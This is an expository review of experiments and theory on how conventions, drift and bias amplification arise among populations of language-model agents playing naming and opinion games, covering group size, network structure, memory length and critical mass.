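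The rule fits less well at the start. A learner that begins with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail gives the first real flip a weight of about one third, even if its long-run α is only 0.05. The first few messages therefore count for more than a fixed α implies, and they arrive when the lead is easiest to change. The even start is also an idealisation, since every model Gupta and colleagues tested favoured heads before seeing a flip. That bias is a good reason to use nonsense labels in drift experiments.

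For newer models, Yang measured how far an agent's rating moves when a neighbour's rating changes by one point. It moved by 0.15 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.18 for GPT-5.5, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-Max and 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If these numbers could be used as α, Tanaka's time scale for 24 agents would be about 1,070 rounds with Claude and 130 with DeepSeek.

These values are at best a rough guide, because the pull depends on the situation. When the neighbour gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's value rose to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell to 0.27. When five neighbours gave their ratings at once, Claude's rose to 0.42. Predicting drift in a working system therefore requires measuring α with the kind of messages its copies exchange.

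### The experiments

Tanaka tested the theory on copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and, separately, of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Both companies have since replaced these models with newer ones. The prompt refers to an object by a code such as "ref_07" and lists three nonsense labels, such as "hdsad" and "vokhg", in a new random order each time. It describes two players who repeatedly choose a label for the same object, and it lists the last ten labels the agent has heard. There are no points and no correct answer.

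Both agents in a pair choose a label, but the listener chooses before it learns the speaker's label, so it cannot copy the speaker. The program then adds the speaker's label to the listener's memory and leaves the speaker's memory unchanged. After every round, the program prompts each agent for a label, without recording the answer in any memory, and estimates U from these answers. Tanaka ran nine group sizes between 2 and 32 for 30 rounds each, with five trials for every combination of model and size.

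The results followed the predicted scaling for both models. The early push per interaction fell roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions needed to reach a U of 0.9 grew roughly as N². For each model, a single value of α fit the rise of U at all group sizes.

The early push is the easier of these two predictions to check. It should fall by a factor of 256 between 2 and 32 agents, whereas under a 1/N law it would fall by a factor of 16. Five trials per point are enough to distinguish these slopes. But the early push cannot be used to distinguish neutral copying from majority copying, because agents that exaggerate their leanings still choose at random when they have none, and so their first push is the same.

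The time to consensus is more informative. If agents exaggerate even small leads, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N. In the minimal naming game it grows as √N, so the number of interactions grows as N^1.5. Under neutral copying, the time varies so much between runs that an average of five runs has a standard error of about 30 per cent. If the trials at all nine sizes are equally informative, they still determine the exponent to within about 0.2. That is enough to distinguish N² from N^1.5, but not from N^1.9.

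This contrasts with the rewarded game, in which 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many rounds as 24 agents did. Removing the reward may have turned fast reinforcement into slow drift. But the two experiments also used different models, prompts and memory lengths, so they do not isolate the effect of the reward. Running one model on the same prompt with and without points would isolate it.

The length of the runs makes the consensus times harder to interpret, because Tanaka averaged only over trials that were still above the threshold after 30 rounds. Under the corrected time scale, 32 agents with three labels would need about 30 rounds to reach the threshold even with α = 1, and about 180 with α = 0.5. Either the agents moved almost all the way towards each new label, or the averages for the largest groups came mainly from their fastest trials. The first explanation is plausible early in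 a run, because a copy with one label in its memory has no other evidence. If a copy repeats a random item from its memory, the first label it hears has a weight of 1, the second a weight of one half, and each new label after the tenth a weight of one tenth. The single fitted α then averages over a quantity that changes during the run. Leaving out slow trials would flatten the curve at large N, so it cannot have produced the steep growth.

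The 0.9 threshold also means different things at different group sizes. Two agents' answers match by luck one time in three, and the program would count this as consensus. Groups of up to 16 reach 0.9 only if all answers are identical, while groups of 24 and 32 can include one dissenter. The smallest groups are therefore a weak basis for estimating how the time to consensus grows with group size.

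Five trials are too few to show much about whether the three labels are equally likely to win. A label with a 50 per cent chance would win 2.5 of five runs on average, compared with 1.7 for a label with a one-third chance. The experiments are a much better test of how fast agreement arises. The sweep over group sizes includes no known bias, so it does not test the crossover formula. To test it, an experimenter could give speakers a small measured bias and count how often each label wins at several group sizes. At Tanaka's crossover size, the formula predicts that the favoured label will win 73 per cent of runs, and it would take about 35 to 40 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from equal odds.

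In a separate experiment, four GPT-4o agents chose from ten labels and sent between one and four of them per message. Tanaka ran ten trials of 120 interactions for each message length m and measured U after every interaction. The early push fell approximately as 1/m.

This supports the view that sampling error drives the early rise, since longer messages contain less of it. The theory also assumes that a model draws each label in a list independently, so the same label can come up twice, but a model might avoid repeating itself. If it never repeated a label, four labels from an evenly divided speaker would reduce the push to one sixth of its single-label value, instead of the one quarter expected from independent draws. The results are closer to independent draws, although ten trials are too few to rule out a moderate tendency to avoid repeats. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a later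 version of the work, adds a choice between municipal budget plans.

### Mixed populations and networks

Each of Tanaka's populations consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. Tanaka leaves mixed populations and networks to future work, but the theory has consequences for both.

Suppose agent i moves a fraction α_i of the way towards each message, and α_i differs between agents. Under neutral sampling, the ordinary average of their probabilities no longer stays constant in expectation. An average that weights agent i by 1/α_i does stay constant in expectation, because the weights offset the differences in how fast agents change. An agent's influence on the outcome is therefore inversely proportional to its α. If Yang's values applied to labels, then in a group with equal numbers of Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro copies, the Claude copies would have 74 per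 cent of the influence because they change more slowly.

Older models of language change offer predictions for networks. *Fixation and consensus times on a network* (Baxter, Blythe and McKane, 2008) showed that when people who talk influence each other equally, the average time to consensus hardly depends on who talks to whom. This result relies on an approximation that requires enough long-range contacts and can fail if a bottleneck cuts off part of the network. Baxter, Blythe and McKane derived it while studying how New Zealand English formed, and concluded that a purely neutral model was hard to reconcile with the evidence.

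Pop and Frey (2013), in *Language change in a multiple group society*, simulated such a bottleneck with two groups of N speakers that began with different variants. If contact between the groups is frequent, the time to consensus grows as N², as in a single population. If the chance q of talking to the other group is small, it grows as N/q.

The same q can count as frequent contact for large groups and rare contact for small ones. A small group settles on one variant before the other group's variant has much chance to spread, while a large group stays mixed long enough to take it up. If copies of a language model behave similarly, two small teams that occasionally read each other's files could keep separate labels for a long time, but two large teams with the same rate of contact would drift as one population.

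## Simulations of how outcomes change as the group grows

Tanaka's sweep over group sizes included no known bias, and most of the two-name experiments used only 24 agents, so they don't show how large a group must be before a hidden bias outweighs luck. With live copies, ten rounds of the naming game among 10,000 agents take 200,000 calls to a model, and a thousand reruns take 200 million. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello, Pastor-Satorras and Baronchelli, 2026) avoids most of these calls by measuring each model's complete response rule once and then simulating populations that follow it. Ariel Flint led the earlier naming-game experiments under the name Flint Ashery.

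### Reading off the response rule

With two words and a memory length of five, an agent can have only a limited number of histories. Each interaction adds one of four possible entries to its record, because the agent and its partner each use one of two words. Counting the empty record and all records of one to five interactions gives

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

histories. The researchers wrote each one into the naming-game prompt. At the point in the answer where the choice appears, they read off the probabilities that the model gave to the two words and rescaled them to add up to 1. A simulated agent looks up its current history in the resulting table and draws a word with the stored probability. Both partners then update their records, as in the live game.

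The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which the study calls Qwen. Each population contained copies of only one model, and any agent could meet any other. The researchers used eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", that earlier work had linked to social bias. According to Quadir's announcement for the university, the simulated groups ranged from two agents to a million.

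The 2025 preprint describes two checks against live copies. In the first, Phi-4 chose between "his" and "her" with a memory length of three. The researchers collected 1,000 live answers for each of the 64 full histories, and in four cases the answers differed significantly from the stored probability. Chance would produce about three such differences at the five per cent level. In the second check, they ran whole populations live at several sizes, with 50 runs per size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama. The winning shares came close to the simulated ones. With 20 runs, the standard error can reach 11 percentage points, so this check could detect only large errors in the method.

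Slight errors matter here because a small bias can make one outcome certain in a large population. The researchers also ran the three openly available models in a compressed form, which may shift their probabilities a little. The winners in very large groups may therefore be specific to these versions of the models.

### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

In groups of 24, the winning word departed from the agents' first-move preferences in three ways. One was that groups amplified an existing preference. When choosing between "American" and "Mexican", fresh copies of GPT-4o and Llama leaned towards "Mexican", and their populations settled on it more often than this lean would suggest. The minimal naming game produces the same effect if agents that know both words always slightly favour one of them.

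Fresh copies of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", choosing them about equally often, but their populations came to favour "African". For two words, the researchers call an agent neutral if its first-choice probabilities are within about 0.7 percentage points of 50 per cent.

Even a slight initial preference for one word can decide the outcome in a very large group. Suppose that fresh agents choose one word 50.7 per cent of the time and everyone then adopts whichever word leads after the first choices. The favoured word wins about 56 per cent of runs in a group of 100, but 92 per cent in a group of 10,000. If one word wins nearly every run among 100 supposedly neutral agents, that is strong evidence of a bias in how they respond to their histories, but the same result among 10,000 is weak evidence because a slight initial preference could produce it.

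When the options were "straight" and "gay", fresh copies of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "straight", but populations of 24 settled more often on "gay". For Llama, this reversal appears only in groups of six or more, so an experimenter who tested only five or fewer copies would have predicted the wrong winner for every larger group.

The direction of the bias also depends on the model. Fresh copies of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi-4 favoured "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his". All four played by the same rules, so the difference must come from how the models respond to their histories.

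The strength of the bias also varies. At 24 agents, Llama populations settled on the same word in almost every run for a given pair of words, while GPT-4o populations showed only mild biases. The predictions of the minimal naming game, in which an agent's preference never depends on its history, were closest for Phi-4, but even these were far off for five of the eleven pairs. The game cannot produce a preference among neutral agents or reverse an existing one.

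### Label symmetry and hidden selection

Under label symmetry, swapping the two options in an agent's history swaps its choice probabilities. The swap leaves an empty history unchanged, so an agent with no history must choose each option with equal probability. The other 1,364 histories form 682 mirror-image pairs, and the two histories in each pair must have swapped probabilities. A test of the first move therefore checks only one of 683 conditions.

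If all 683 conditions hold, neither word can have an advantage at any group size, because every possible run has an equally likely mirror image in which A and B are swapped. Each word must therefore win half of the runs that end in agreement. If one word reliably wins more than half, the response rule breaks label symmetry somewhere.

A small example shows how this can happen without any first-move preference.

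1. Every agent starts with no history and picks A or B with equal probability.
2. Two random agents meet. If they use the same name, nothing changes.
3. If their names differ, a coin toss selects one of them to reconsider. An A user switches to B 49 per cent of the time, and a B user switches to A 51 per cent of the time.

The agents are slightly less likely to abandon A than B. In every mixed state, the number of A users is 51/49 times as likely to rise as to fall, so the Moran formula applies with r of about 1.04. Averaging the formula over all possible results of the first choices gives A's overall chance of winning. The second column of results below uses the same switching rule, but fresh agents pick A only 45 per cent of the time.

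| Group size | A wins if 50% of first picks are A | A wins if 45% of first picks are A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 49% |
| 100 | 88% | 85% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

*How often A wins when agents hold on to it slightly more firmly*

When first choices are evenly split, A loses fewer than three runs in a billion in a group of a thousand, yet sampling fresh copies would not reveal its advantage, however many were sampled. When A starts with 45 per cent of first choices, it loses more often than it wins in groups of up to eleven agents and wins more often in larger ones. First choices largely determine the winner in a small group, but A's small advantage in later interactions has more influence as the group grows. Llama's reversal at six agents could arise in the same way.

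Sampling answers is an inefficient way to find such an asymmetry. Even an experimenter who knows where to look would need about 9,800 answers for each of the two histories to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 49 and 51 per cent. Another advantage of the method Flint and colleagues used is that it reads the probabilities directly from the model, which reveals the difference at once.

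### Why large groups become predictable

For every model and word pair, the more successful word won a growing share of runs as the group grew, until it won every run that ended in agreement. The group size at which this happened varied widely. Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall" always settled on the same word even with two agents, while the outcome for Qwen populations choosing between "Black" and "White" remained unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents.

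"Always" here means in every one of a finite number of simulations. If one word wins all of 1,000 runs, the other could still have up to about a 0.3 per cent chance of winning. A group of two can be this predictable only if fresh agents hardly ever both start with the losing word, or if they abandon it even after matching on it.

To explain the certainty, Flint and colleagues considered an infinitely large population, in which random variation averages out. Let x_k be the share of agents with history k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. The shares then change according to

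dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term covers agents that lose history k because a new interaction changes their record. The double sum adds up all the interactions that produce history k. Physicists call this a mean-field equation because each agent responds to the population average. The equation contains no randomness, and all agents start with an empty record, so an infinite population evolves the same way every time.

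In most cases, that path leads to a state in which every record contains only one word. That state is stable if deviations from it die out. Suppose that every record is full of A and one agent says B. That use of B enters both partners' records and may lead them to say B later, before it drops out. If each use of B leads to fewer than one further use on average, B dies out, and if it leads to more than one, B spreads.

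For most combinations of model and word pair, either the favoured word's state is the only stable one or both words' states are stable. If both are stable, the starting point determines which one the population reaches. An infinite population with empty records always starts on the favoured word's side of the boundary between the two. In a small group, random early choices can carry the population across that boundary. As the group grows, these fluctuations shrink until crossings practically stop.

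The preprint reports two stable states for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large population of copies of either model that already used the losing word would therefore stay locked into it, even though it would never choose that word from an empty start. With Llama, only one state is stable for six of the pairs, so a few stray uses of the favoured word can be enough to displace the other, much as Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q for M in the earlier experiments.

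Some populations never agree. In large Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more", both uniform states, in which every agent uses the same word, are unstable, so the agents keep using a mixture of the two. For "old" and "young", one uniform state is unstable and the other is almost exactly on the border of stability, and large populations again often fail to agree. Small populations can still meet the study's criterion for consensus, which is that at least 98 per cent of interactions in the last three rounds are matches. A few small Qwen populations failed to agree on "husband" or "wife" within the 1,000-round limit, but large ones always agreed.

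The researchers found the same growth in predictability with other memory lengths, payoffs and temperatures. They also found it when agents exchanged short explanations for their choices, but this version was too expensive to test across the full range of group sizes.

### How quickly the bias takes over

In simulations where populations of GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9 per cent of runs with three agents, 72.0 per cent with ten and 98.1 per cent with a hundred. With a thousand agents, it won 100 per cent of runs, after rounding.

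When a group starts evenly split, both the Moran process and Tanaka's bias formula make the log-odds of the favoured option (the natural logarithm of its odds) proportional to the group size N. For GPT-4o, the log-odds rose about tenfold, from 0.40 to 3.94, as the group grew about 33-fold, from three agents to a hundred.

| Group size | Log-odds of "African" | Observed wins | Prediction if log-odds are proportional to N | Prediction if an early lead decides |
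|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 72.0% | 79% | 68% |
| 100 | 3.94 | 98.1% | 99.9998% | 93% |

*Both predictions start from the observed result for three agents*

If the log-odds had grown in proportion to group size, "African" would have lost only about one run in 650,000 in a group of 100. It actually lost about one in 53, far too many for sampling error in the simulations to explain.

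The likely reason is that agents in the naming game are rewarded for matching, so they reinforce whichever word is ahead. Flint and colleagues found that the most common time to consensus in this game grew only with the logarithm of N at intermediate sizes. The first few rounds therefore largely settle the outcome, leaving little chance for a bias that acts later to change it. Under near-neutral copying, by contrast, a larger group reduces the noise in each round and also gives the bias more rounds to act, because the time to fixation grows in proportion to N.

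Suppose that the bias gives "African" the same average lead after a few rounds in a group of any size, and that the word leading at that point wins. The random variation in the lead shrinks as 1/√N, so the average lead, measured in standard deviations, grows as √N. The normal distribution then gives the predictions in the last column.

The observed figures lie between the two predictions, but much closer to the second. "African" gained somewhat faster than an early lead alone would explain, possibly because the bias appears only once agents have a history. A group of three may agree before the bias has had much effect, which would lower the starting figure and make the later growth look steeper. The fit is suggestive, but three informative group sizes are too few to establish the mechanism.

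If this explanation is right, the crossover size depends more strongly on the bias than it does in the Moran process. Halving the bias would require four times as many agents for an equally reliable outcome, rather than twice as many as in the Moran process. The range from two to 10,000 agents would then correspond to biases that differ by a factor of about 70, rather than about 5,000.

### When every agent sees the whole group

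Each agent in these simulations remembers at most five interactions, whether the group has ten members or a million. Adding agents reduces the influence of chance but doesn't change the rule each agent uses to respond. If agents can see everyone's current choice, however, a larger group also makes the prompt longer, which may change how the model responds.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested this with ten models in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. At each step, the program prompted one random agent with a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, which were letters such as "k" and "z", and had it choose which opinion to support. Agents had no memory and earned no points for agreeing. The program also swapped the two letters at random between steps, which removed any preference for one letter and so, in effect, imposed label symmetry on the group.

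Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how closely an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. Near an even split, β = 1 gives the same probabilities as neutral copying, and small leads tend to grow only if β is greater than 1.

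Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, because an agent may depart even from a unanimous group. Under the formula, the probability of this is about e^(−2β). The expected number of such departures stays below one per round only if β exceeds ½ ln N, the threshold that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia derive. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for a thousand.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the threshold rose. The researchers estimated that agents could reliably reach agreement in groups of up to about 30 with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Beyond these critical sizes, the expected time to agreement grows exponentially with N.

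Difficulty with counting does not seem to explain the decline. When asked only for the most frequent letter in a sequence, the models did nearly as well with 501 letters as with 51. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly followed the majority in the opinion experiment, found the most frequent letter in 80 per cent of the longest sequences, although the letters in these were almost evenly split.

Larger groups became less likely to agree in this experiment, whereas in the simulations by Flint and colleagues the winner became more predictable. The reward in the naming game may contribute to the difference. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that adding goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier.

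The weakening of the majority force is not universal either. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used a similar set-up with nine mostly newer models and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions. They left out the swapping of labels and added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

In tests of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, using three opinion pairs and groups of 20 to 500, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly as the group grew, while the bias tended to shrink.

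The winner can become more predictable as the group grows, even if the bias shrinks. When agents start with coin-toss choices, the random lead, as a share of the group, shrinks by a factor of five between 20 and 500 agents. If the bias shrinks by less than that and the majority force does not fall, the favoured opinion should win more reliably in the larger group.

A large group that starts unevenly split can just as reliably settle on the opinion its members do not favour. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent facing an even split picks the favoured opinion 60 per cent of the time. According to the formula, a very large group moves towards that opinion if more than about 40 per cent of its members hold it at the start. If fewer do, the group moves towards the other opinion and stays there.

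Gemma 3 27B behaved in this way for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs. When groups of 50 started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved towards self-identification. When only a tenth of the agents started with that opinion, almost every run ended with biological classification. In another test, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological classification to a group of 50. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the added agents had left.

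## Experiments on who talks to whom and how much agents remember

In most of the simulations described so far, agents could meet anyone in their group and remembered five interactions. Three studies from 2026 changed who meets whom, how much agents remember, or both. Two ran live models, mostly in groups of 10 or 16 agents. The third simulated up to 100,000 agents that followed measured response rules. None used the leading models of late 2026.

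If agents copy neutrally and names start in random positions, the network and the memory length should affect only how long agreement takes. Agents that follow the majority of what they remember may instead form neighbourhoods that keep using different names.

### The same winner on most networks

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the response rules that Flint and colleagues had extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, so their simulations didn't query any live models. They kept the eleven word pairs and the memory length of five, and compared a mixed population with three networks. On the regular network, every agent had four randomly chosen contacts. On the nearly even network, agents had at least four contacts and, in a population of 10,000, an average of 4.8. On the hub network, agents also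 had at least four, but the average was 8.6 and a few had up to 100. The team ran each combination of model, word pair, network and population size 1,000 times, or 300 times with 100,000 agents.

Across four models and eleven word pairs, agents reached agreement in every run for 42 of the 44 combinations. In 40 of these, the same word won most runs on every network and at every size. Theory predicts this for a constant bias in populations this large. In a related experiment with live agents that discussed opinions on various networks, Yazici and Sayed (2026) found that the final opinion depended on the topic and the model's biases, and hardly at all on the agents' starting opinions.

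Both exceptions involve GPT-4o. When its agents chose between "he" and "she", "she" won 95 per cent of runs in a mixed population of 1,000 and every run in larger ones. On the regular network, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 per cent with 10,000 and all runs with 100,000. When the choice was between "tall" and "short", "tall" won at least 99.5 per cent of runs in mixed populations, but "short" usually won on the regular network and, less reliably, on the nearly even one.

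The sparse network must have changed the direction of the bias to produce these reversals. Stronger drift alone would move the probability of winning towards one half but never past it, and this effect weakens as the population grows. "He" instead became more certain to win in larger populations.

On the regular network, the cause must be that agents keep meeting the same partners. If the program reshuffled the links before every interaction, each agent would meet random members of the whole population, as in a mixed one. Fixed partners probably change which histories are common, because several entries in an agent's record may come from the same neighbour. The isothermal theorem assumes a constant advantage, but in the naming game an agent's bias depends on its history, so a different mix of histories can favour a different word.

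### The missing tally of winners

The word pairs in these simulations carry social associations, so they are a poor test of drift between equal options. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, by Aliakbar Mehdizadeh and Martin Hilbert, comes closer to such a test. Sixteen live copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash played the naming game with ten letters, and each copy had three fixed neighbours. The researchers ran each combination of eight networks and three memory lengths (2, 5 and 10) 18 times, for a total of 432 runs.

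Mehdizadeh and Hilbert first prompted the model 2,000 times with an empty record, and the ten letters came up about equally often (p = 0.83). If copying were neutral, each letter should win about a tenth of the runs that end in agreement. They report how many letters survived in each run, but not which ones, so this central prediction of the drift account remains untested.

The even first moves can't replace that tally, because populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 favoured some letters despite similarly even first moves. Even 100 runs ending in agreement would be informative, since a letter with twice its fair chance would win about 20 of them instead of 10, a difference of more than three standard deviations. The researchers plan to publish the full output of their simulations, which would let anyone count the winners.

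### Why sparse contact delays agreement

In the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, agents based on GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ agreed fastest in mixed populations and slowest on the regular network. With QwQ, agreement on the regular network took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as in the mixed population, depending on the word pair. Raising the number of contacts from 4 to 16 reduced this to at most 1.8 times as long for every pair. Llama did not follow this pattern, and the order of the networks was reversed for three of its word pairs.

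Drift predicts a much smaller delay. Neutral copying on a random network where each agent has four contacts takes about 1.5 times as long to reach consensus as in a mixed population. This is because a meeting changes nothing unless the two agents disagree, and neighbours that have copied each other disagree only two thirds as often as random pairs.

Drift would also take far longer. From an even start, 10,000 mixed agents would need about 6,900 rounds to agree by drift, even if they remembered only one item. The slowest of the 42 combinations on the hub network took a median of 281 rounds. The agents must therefore reinforce whichever word is ahead, and the delay arises because different neighbourhoods reinforce different words. Consistent with this, reshuffling the hub network's links before every interaction sped up agreement in 31 of the 42 combinations and cut the time by 45 per cent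 in the ten slowest.

Agents with many contacts were only slightly ahead of the rest. They typically reached a given rate of successful matches in about two thirds of the time taken by agents with four or five contacts, but by that point they had taken part in about eight times as many interactions. An agent's success thus depended more on the whole population's progress toward a shared name than on its own experience. This resembles the first stage of the voter model, in which a name's share quickly becomes similar among agents with many contacts and agents with few.

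### A split that fixed neighbours can end

The two remaining combinations are the Llama pairs "old" and "young", and "less" and "more", for which large mixed populations keep using both words. With "old" and "young", every run on the regular and nearly even networks reached agreement at all sizes from 1,000 to 100,000 agents. On the regular network, the median time rose only from 64 to 79 rounds over that range. On the hub network, 7 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents reached agreement, and none did with more agents. With "less" and "more", runs reached agreement only on the regular network with 1,000 agents, and only a tenth of them did so.

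Neither neutral copying nor majority copying predicts a lasting split in a mixed population. The split arises because Llama's response rule pushes the population back towards a mixture, and the times to agreement in small groups fit this explanation. Under drift, doubling a mixed group from 100 to 200 agents would only double the average time to agreement. When the researchers did this, the time rose about 12-fold for "old" and "young" and about 200-fold for "less" and "more".

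When 200 agents chose between "less" and "more", they took an average of 188,700 rounds to agree in a mixed group and 87 on the regular network. This effect depends on fixed partners, since none of the large populations reached agreement with either pair of words when the program reshuffled the links before every interaction. Two neighbours that meet repeatedly can settle on a word before others disturb them, but it is not clear how these local agreements grow into one that covers 100,000 agents.

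### How many conversations it takes to overturn a convention

Passaro and colleagues also measured critical mass, the share of committed agents needed to succeed in half of the runs. On the hub network, the median critical mass was 3 per cent when the committed agents were the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they were the agents with the fewest contacts.

Counting contacts instead of agents removes almost all of this difference. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 55 contacts each, against an average of 8.6, so they fill about 16 per cent of the places in all interactions. The least-connected 35 per cent, most of which have four contacts, also fill about 16 per cent. These medians pool four models and eleven word pairs, but they suggest that a population typically abandons a convention once committed agents supply about a sixth of what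 the others hear, regardless of how many committed agents there are.

Mixed populations can give a misleading estimate of critical mass. For the words that Phi-4 populations favour, the median critical mass falls from 29 per cent in a mixed population to 13 per cent on the regular network with randomly placed committed agents, while for Llama's favoured words it rises from 24 to 31 per cent.

### Local conventions among live agents

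The live agents that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied often settled without agreeing on one letter. Within about 200 interactions, half the runs had narrowed to three letters or fewer, but only a minority had narrowed to one.

The researchers divided their eight networks into two types. In decentralised networks, links reach across the whole group, so any two agents are only a few steps apart. In centralised networks, a few agents connect tight clusters. Despite their names, all agents in both types have the same number of contacts. Each run lasted 1,600 interactions, or 100 rounds. The study calls every interaction a round, so the table gives both counts.

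| Network type | Memory length | Settling time | Matches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 interactions (26 rounds) | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 5 | 482 interactions (30 rounds) | 91.5% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 interactions (38 rounds) | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 interactions (58 rounds) | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 5 | 284 interactions (18 rounds) | 90.6% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 interactions (12 rounds) | 89.1% |

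*Average settling times and matching rates among 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash*

Settling time is the point after which the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, which may be more than one. A group can therefore settle quickly by splitting into clusters that each keep a different letter. Longer memory left more letters in use on both centralised and decentralised networks, and the centralised ones kept more at every memory length.

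Drift also predicts more surviving letters when memory is long, because a slower process has eliminated fewer of them by the end of the run. But by the earlier formula, a memory of ten items slows drift 18 times as much as a memory of two, whereas the settling time on decentralised networks rose by only about half. If copying were neutral, agents with a ten-item memory would still fail to match in most of their interactions after 100 rounds, but these agents matched in 85 to 89 per cent. Drift also doesn't explain why longer memory makes centralised networks settle sooner.

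Majority-following explains most of this. An agent inside a cluster hears the same letter from most of its neighbours, and a long record of that letter outweighs an occasional different letter from outside. With a memory of two, one different letter fills half the record, so the borders between clusters probably keep moving, much as they do under neutral copying on a ring. On decentralised networks, long records hold conflicting letters from across the group, which delays decisions.

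The agents' individual choices also suggest that they follow the majority. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared these choices with two standard rules from game theory. Under fictitious play, an agent counts its partners' remembered choices and favours the most common one. Under reinforcement learning, it favours the letter that has earned it the highest average score. Fictitious play predicted the choices better at every memory length. But both rules treat all letters alike, so a good fit does not rule out a small preference for particular letters.

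Agents that connect clusters match their partners less often. The study measures an agent's position by betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other agents that run through it. An agent whose share was ten percentage points above the network's average matched its partners about five to seven points less often. This drop was smallest with a memory of two, as one would expect if old, conflicting entries cause it.

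The fragmentation resembles that among people who played the naming game with four fixed partners. The simulated agents of Passaro and colleagues also had few partners but nearly always agreed. One reason may be that they chose between only two words, one of which usually had an advantage, so the border between two neighbourhoods kept moving in the same direction. Ten letters that appeal about equally don't push the border in one direction. Another possible reason is that random networks contain few tight clusters in which a losing word could survive. Some of the 16-agent groups might also have agreed if the runs had lasted longer than 100 rounds.

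### Agreement without memory, and agreement that does not last

Copies that remember nothing cannot learn from each other. Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested this case in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*. They ran models that anyone can download, from TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters to a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each turn, the program split ten copies of a model into five random pairs. Each copy chose one of ten nonsense syllables, such as "sol" or "vel", and scored a point if it matched its partner. A run lasted 200 turns, each counted as half a round.

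None of the 45 runs without memory ended in agreement. When the prompt listed an agent's last three or ten interactions, all 90 runs reached agreement at some point and 76 ended in it. In another test, the prompt kept the records but replaced the partner's label with "hidden", and the group did not agree on any turn. This is evidence against the idea that copies agree just because they recall how such games end.

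The copies must have preferred some of the syllables, though, so they did not start out neutral. In the runs without memory, 21 to 26 per cent of all pairs of agents had the same label in the last turn, whereas ten equally likely labels would give 10 per cent. Every agent saw the list in its own random order, so the position of a label cannot explain the excess.

Saab and Abdallah do not tabulate the winning labels either. In their examples, copies of Qwen2.5-7B settled on "zel" at both memory lengths and all three temperatures. These six results are weaker evidence of a bias toward "zel" than six independent runs would be, because the examples share a random seed and therefore the same sequence of shuffled lists.

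TinyLlama shows a clear bias in how it responds to a history. It ranked "sol" first in 30 of 30 tests when all three records showed "sol", but never ranked "vel" first when all three showed "vel". Under label symmetry, the two results would be the same. The Qwen2.5 models followed whichever label the records showed in every test, although a test with unanimous records cannot reveal a slight asymmetry.

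Groups of the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached agreement in all 72 runs with memory, which used random pairing or one of three rules that deliberately paired disagreeing agents. They also lost agreement in every run, 33 times on average, and only 31 runs ended in agreement. Groups of the 32-billion-parameter version lost agreement in just 3 of 72 runs and ended in agreement every time. The smaller model's confidence in its label at first agreement matched the larger model's, so the difference arose afterwards.

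The 14-billion-parameter model gives more weight to the latest record than the 32-billion-parameter model does. When the researchers showed them two records of one label and a newer record of another, the smaller model ranked the newer label first in 92 per cent of tests and the larger model in 25 per cent. With four older records instead of two, the figures were 69 and 3 per cent.

An agent that always follows its newest record in effect copies a single item, as in the Moran process, so its group has no lock-in to stop stray labels from spreading. The larger model comes closer to following the majority, which suppresses stray labels.

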